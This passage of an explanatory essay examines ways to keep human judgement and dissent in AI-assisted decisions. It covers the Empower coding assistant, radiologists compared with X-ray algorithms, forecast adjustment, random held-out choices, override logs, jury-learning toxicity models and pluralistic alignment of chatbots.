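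In those simulations, one language model played a programmer solving competition problems, and other models assisted it. The programmer succeeded nearly three times as often with Empower as with an assistant trained on the same programs without the stopping rule, an average increase of 192%.

Ellis and colleagues also had 18 people each work on a Python problem for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. Fourteen said they would rather use the Empower assistant. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the other assistant, and people accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2%. On these figures, each person accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other. People also deleted less of what they had accepted from Empower.

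This is reasonable evidence that programmers like an assistant that makes fewer and shorter suggestions. It is weaker evidence for the stopping rule, because the other assistant was an untrained model with a cap on the length of its suggestions. The 4-bit threshold was also much looser than the one in the simulations, because people in a pilot study had tended to prefer it. In the email example, "can't" falls within 4 bits, so the assistant would also have learned from that email to answer the invitation.

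### Hard to predict and important

The method takes its name from *empowerment*, a measure of how much a person's own actions determine what happens next. The version that Ellis and colleagues use is

empowerment = H(action) − H(action | future),

where H is uncertainty in bits. The first term is how uncertain an observer is about the person's next action. The second is how uncertain the observer would still be after seeing everything that followed. If the action left its mark on the future, the observer could work backwards to it, and the second term would be small.

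Empowerment can't exceed the first term, so a predictable action always scores low. Ellis and colleagues use this to justify having the assistant write the predictable text. But an unpredictable action can score low too. If someone picks one of two identical blue pens, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty both before and after the choice, so the empowerment is zero. Empower estimates only the first term, so it would leave the choice of pen to the person.

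The opposite error, giving a low score to an important decision because it is easy to predict, is more serious. The devout Christian's decision to go to church on Easter Sunday scores close to zero, however much it matters to them. Decisions that are hard to predict are often important too. For example, users rejected Claude Code's plans far more often than its routine permission requests. But a designer who wants to leave the important decisions to people needs some other way to identify them, such as asking people which decisions they want to keep.

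A coding suggestion also does nothing until the programmer accepts it. Ellis and colleagues propose that future assistants could work out when someone "would predictably take an action" and take it automatically. Such assistants would preempt the person's choice using the same estimate of surprise.

### Cases that programs can't tell apart

Empower hands over to a person when a model's confidence is low. But a model can also make a wrong prediction with high confidence where a person would have been right. The researchers who audited doctors' expertise looked for such cases by pairing patients with identical records, a method that can't be used on chest X-rays because no two are identical. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024), by three of those researchers, replaces identical records with *algorithmic indistinguishability*.

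They start with a class of programs, such as every program a hospital could realistically use. A group of patients is indistinguishable if no program in the class can tell which members of the group have the disease. Formally, for every program *f*,

|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α within the group,

where X is the patient's data, Y is the outcome and α is a small number. The covariance, Cov, is zero when the program's predictions don't rise or fall with the outcome. The method sorts all patients into groups like this, then checks in each group whether the expert's judgement does rise and fall with the outcome. If so, it uses the expert's judgement there. Otherwise it ignores the expert.

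Suppose a group contains 100 patients, half of them ill, and the programs can't tell any of them apart. The best a program can do is give everyone a 50% risk, which has an average squared error of 0.25. A doctor says "ill" for 40 of the 50 who are ill and 10 of the 50 who are not. If the hospital predicts 80% when the doctor says "ill" and 20% otherwise, the error falls to 0.16. Alur and colleagues prove that the improvement over any program in the class is at least four times the square of the covariance between the doctor's judgment and the outcome, give or take 2α. Here the covariance is 0.15, and 4 × 0.15² = 0.09, which equals the drop in error from 0.25 to 0.16.

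A test of the method used 500 chest X-rays, which eight leading programs and three radiologists checked for a collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists and the programs did about equally well. But every program classified the same 148 patients (29.6%) as having a collapsed lung. The published percentages imply that 106 of them had the condition and 42 did not. The first radiologist correctly cleared 18 of those 42.

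That radiologist also missed 17 of the 106 real cases. A hospital that followed the radiologist in this group would be right about 107 of the 148 patients, while the programs were right about 106. The benefit comes from treating disagreement as a sign that a diagnosis is uncertain. Of the patients the radiologist called ill, 79% were ill, compared with 49% of those the radiologist did not call ill, so the hospital could send the latter for another scan.

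The radiologists had no information beyond the X-rays, so they were noticing something in the images that the programs had failed to learn. However, the study took the majority opinion of five other radiologists as the truth, so a mistake that radiologists tend to share would have counted in their favour.

Alur and colleagues found a similar pattern when people guessed from a photograph whether a group had escaped from an escape room. A program was right 72.2% of the time and the best group of human guessers 67.3%, but people's guesses contained information that no program in a large class of simple programs could extract from the photos' recorded features.

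The method needs outcomes that the prediction doesn't influence and conditions that stay much the same. It also needs experts to keep judging cases that the programs judge just as well on average. That takes paid time, and a hospital that had dismissed its radiologists could no longer do it.

### Helping people judge when to override

People who know something useful don't always use it well. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, gave people an algorithm's predictions of demand for 20 products and let them adjust each one. People tended to average their own guess with the algorithm's prediction, giving the prediction the same weight every time, even when they had information the algorithm lacked. This increased their errors by 20% to 61%.

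Suppose an ice-cream seller's program predicts 100 sales every day, but the seller guesses 140 on Saturday and again on Tuesday. The seller is right on Saturday because they know about a street festival that the program has no record of. On Tuesday they are only feeling hopeful, and the program's prediction is right. If the seller splits the difference each time, they order 120, which is too few on Saturday and too many on Tuesday.

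One remedy is to tell people which facts the algorithm uses, even if nobody can explain how it combines them. This reduced errors by 25%. In a further experiment, errors fell by 34% when the researchers steered people away from averaging and towards adjusting the prediction only for what they alone knew. An earlier paper, *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Someone who says only how far the algorithm's prediction should move because of the festival leaves out the random errors about the weather and the day of the week that their complete forecast would include.

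This advice suits questions with a right answer. A travel assistant could usefully ask, "Is there anything about this trip I don't know?", but the traveller is entitled to pick the train even if the answer is no.

Another way to keep people's own judgement is to record it before they see any advice. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, had 1,096 people estimate how likely defendants were to break the terms of their release. In one group of 218, each person made an estimate, and a program then showed them an algorithm's estimate only if it predicted that this would help, which it did in 37% of cases. This group scored 0.781, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.770 for people who always saw the algorithm's estimate after making their own and 0.719 for people who never saw it.

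The 218 people who got advice only at selected moments accepted it 73.5% of the time, compared with 30.5% for those who got it every time. Choosing the right moments explains little of the difference, because people who got advice about as often but at random moments accepted it 68.3% of the time. Giving advice less often seems to make people take it more seriously. The participants were online workers, not judges. The arrangement saves no labour, since someone still has to judge every case, but it records what people thought before the algorithm could influence them.

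In Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's (2025) analysis of fact-checking, the best policy lets the AI decide when it is confident and sends the uncertain cases to people. Showing people the AI's prediction adds almost nothing.

That rule is easy to apply and sensible if confidence is a good guide to who knows more, but the X-ray cases give reason to doubt that. A hospital that treated agreement among the eight programs as a sign of confidence would have automated exactly the 148 cases in which the radiologists had something to add. Someone has to test the confident cases too, at least occasionally.

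### Choices held out at random

A company can test its system's predictions, and directly remedy censored feedback, by letting the person decide a small random share of the cases the system would have handled alone.

People should make the choice with nothing filled in, because a suggestion can change their answer. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2025), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, had 18 people mark events in ambiguous videos and label each event normal or abnormal. Each person worked on five videos with an AI's suggestions on screen and five without. The suggestions made people 23% faster and their annotations more alike. The variety of labels barely changed, so much of the lost disagreement was probably trivial, about the second at which an event began. But the researchers could see this only because they had unaided annotations for comparison,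 which took 190 seconds each on average, 44 seconds longer than the assisted ones.

How many held-out choices a company needs depends on how small a change it wants to notice. Suppose travellers used to depart from 3% of automatic bookings when asked, and the true rate has risen to 5%. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of held-out choices it needs before the change, and again after it, is about

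n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and 7.85 follows from the 80% and the 5%. Here that is 7.85 × 0.0766 / 0.0004, or about 1,500 each time. If a long record has already established the 3%, about 670 new cases are enough. A rise from 3% to 4% would take about 5,300 before and after, while a rise to 10% would take only about 190.

For a large company, this brings back few of the interruptions people wanted to avoid. If 10,000 customers each have 100 automatic bookings a year, holding out 1% means asking each customer about one extra booking a year. The company would get 1,500 answers in about eight weeks.

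But an average over 10,000 people can hide a big change in one of them. For example, the assistant might be 99% sure that the traveller who has gone off short flights will accept each booking, when the true probability is 60%. If it held out ten of this traveller's bookings, the chance of at least two refusals would be 95%. If the 99% were correct, that chance would be under 1%.

By the earlier figures for the value of asking, each question at 99% confidence loses 0.5 and gains 0.2, so ten questions lose 3 overall. Each booking made on the outdated forecast is worth 7.5 less than asking would have been. If the refusals lead the company to start asking again, and this prevents 20 such bookings, the company gains 150. The ten questions are therefore worthwhile if the chance of such a change is more than about 2%.

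Letting people make a choice that the system would normally make for them should never remove a protection. A hospital can randomly show some of the vaccine reminders that its filter would hide, which at worst wastes a few seconds. The maker of a coding agent can learn which commands programmers would refuse by asking them about a random few, while still running the automatic check on those commands. If people became careless because they were asked so often, they may also answer better when asked rarely.

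### A log of overrides

Held-out choices show how often people disagree with the system, but not why. To learn why, a company needs a log that records, each time someone departs from the prediction, what the system predicted, which options the person saw, what they chose, the reason in their own words, and how things turned out. The company also needs someone to read the log. If the traveller who took the noon train gave a reason, the company could distinguish between explanations that all fit a bare record of the choice.

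| Reason the traveller gives | What a reviewer could do |
|---|---|
| "I tapped the wrong row" | Fix the screen and leave the entry out of training |
| "My doctor says I can't fly this week" | Add a place to record temporary limits on travel |
| "I always take the train if it's under four hours" | Retrain the assistant |
| "We've stopped flying short distances" | Give recent trips more weight |
| "I didn't know until I compared them" | Keep asking about trips like this one |

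Retraining, the usual remedy, is appropriate for only two of the five. Reading the entries needn't take long: in the invented example, a reviewer spending five minutes on each of the assistant's 25 departures per 1,000 choices would finish in about two hours. The reasons won't always be accurate, because people often give a plausible explanation instead of the real one. But even a poor explanation can point to a fault, such as the broken queries in Allegheny County.

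A log preserves bad decisions along with good ones. At the teaching hospital where researchers reviewed overridden medication alerts, about 40% of the overrides were inappropriate, and a busy clinician's reason for one of those may sound as convincing as a good reason. So the log should also include outcomes, and someone other than the person who overrode the alert should review them. A pharmacist can still stop a dangerous prescription while logging the prescriber's disagreement.

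Dissent records are also sensitive. The traveller's reason reveals a medical problem to a travel company, and a hospital's log shows which nurse overrides the system most. If staff think managers will use the log against them, they will override less or give harmless reasons, and the log will stop being informative. A company can make reasons optional, separate them from names after the review, and delete them after a fixed time. But then nobody can ask the person a follow-up question or notice that the same nurse was right every time.

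Finally, the log is excellent training data, and a company will be tempted to use it only for that. Training on it isn't wrong in itself, since a traveller who has explained a fixed rule about short journeys would be annoyed if the assistant ignored it. Training on old held-out choices doesn't spoil the measurement either, as long as the company keeps drawing new ones that the model hasn't seen.

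When the retrained model does well, someone may propose to stop drawing held-out cases. The departure rate will look its best then, but without those cases a company won't record the next change in what people want. It could guard against this by fixing the held-out share in advance and giving control of it to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the number of automatic bookings.

### Juries of modelled people

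The disagreements discussed so far have been between a system and one person. People also often disagree with one another, for example about whether an online comment is abusive. Developers usually train the system on the majority's answer. According to earlier research described in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), the majority may be systematically mistaken about a comment that attacks a group that is a minority among the people rating it.

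*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) keeps the individual ratings in a large set of comments and trains a model on them to predict how each rater would score a new comment, from 0 for harmless to 4 for extremely toxic. A moderator then specifies the make-up of a jury of 12, for example six women and six men. The system finds raters who fit, predicts each one's rating and takes the average. It repeats this with 100 different juries of the same make-up and uses the median of their averages. The comment counts as toxic if that median is 1 or above.

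Suppose a comment mocks a small religion, and members of that religion would rate its toxicity 4 while everyone else would rate it 0. Under a majority vote, the comment is classified as harmless. The result is the same with a 12-person jury that includes two members of the religion, because the average rating is 8/12, or 0.67. With three members, the average is 12/12, or 1, and the comment is classified as toxic. Somebody has to decide whether the jury should include two or three, and the method makes that decision visible. It can also show the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict.

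People in the same group don't all give the same ratings. Gordon and colleagues' model predicted individual raters' scores with an average error of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes one prediction for everybody. When the model was given only the groups a rater belonged to, the error was 0.81. Group membership therefore accounted for about a third of the improvement, and information about the individual rater accounted for the rest. The improvement was largest where the standard classifier had done worst. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

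The researchers then asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries. The 16 juries they could analyse had, on average, 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original data implied. These juries reversed about 14% of the standard classifier's decisions, and the reversals tended to involve comments on which the original raters had disagreed.

Each of these jurors is a model of a person judging, and none of the people represented reads the comment. The method preserves the disagreement people expressed when they rated the original data but gives them no way to disagree now. If a word becomes a slur next year, the jury will still treat it as harmless. In this respect, the method preempts the choices of twelve people instead of one, and a platform that used it would still need to send a random share of comments to human raters.

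The models are also least reliable for the people they are supposed to protect. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms that predict individuals' ratings on 46 datasets, and found that they did worse for people who disagreed more with everyone else. Some of that is unavoidable, since a rater who clicks at random will disagree a lot and be impossible to predict. But predictions would also be worse for a thoughtful dissenter, because such systems fill gaps in a person's data by borrowing from others who seem similar, and fewer people resemble a dissenter.

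Lowmanstone and colleagues found no significant sign that people who had supplied fewer ratings got worse predictions. This suggests that raters can protect their privacy by holding back some of their opinions without the system representing them less well. To build a varied jury, a platform has to store raters' ethnicity, politics and perhaps sexual orientation next to their opinions, and Gordon and colleagues warn that an attacker might recover this information. They also warn that a platform could use its jury to avoid blame for a decision, even though the platform chose the jurors.

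### Dissent in a model's training data

Chatbot developers face the same problem when several people rate the same answer. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of chatbot answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. When two or more people rated the same answer, their scores differed about 85% of the time. The researchers trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings, handling the disagreement in five ways, and measured how much less toxic each model's answers became.

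| What the models trained on | Average reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average rating | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| The first person's rating | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful signal. Keeping only unanimous answers worked poorly, which fits this conclusion, though that method also discarded most of the data. But averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, and an average doesn't show who disagreed or whether anyone did. Three people who all choose 3 have the same average as three who choose 1, 3 and 5. So the benefit seems to come more from letting the minority's ratings affect the score than from keeping their views separate.

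Lower toxicity is also a narrow measure of success. Another language model scored the answers, and the trained models still gave everyone the same kind of answer. The men in the study rated answers as less toxic than the women did, so reducing toxicity by one standard leaves open whose standard to use.

Giving each user a chatbot with their own standard could hide disagreement between users. A thousand chatbots could each agree with their own user, and none of those users would learn that the others saw things differently. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this kind of personalisation, which is about whether an answer suits one particular person, from *pluralistic alignment*, which is about how a model's behaviour represents many people's differing preferences.

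*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) proposes that when a decision has to be the same for everyone, systems should document the conflicting views alongside the reasons for the decision. (*Selbstzweck* is German for an end in itself, which is how the paper says developers should treat variation in human judgement.) It also recommends that developers keep each rater's label in the data used to train chatbots, because standard training rewards a model equally for a decisive answer whether the raters were unanimous or split.

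A platform has to either keep a comment or remove it, but it can publish the decision with a note that 5 of 12 jurors were predicted to disagree and why, much as a court publishes a minority opinion. The note takes more storage and explanation, and some readers will use it to attack the decision. But if opinion shifts, the next moderator to review a similar comment will know that the question was close and which arguments lost.
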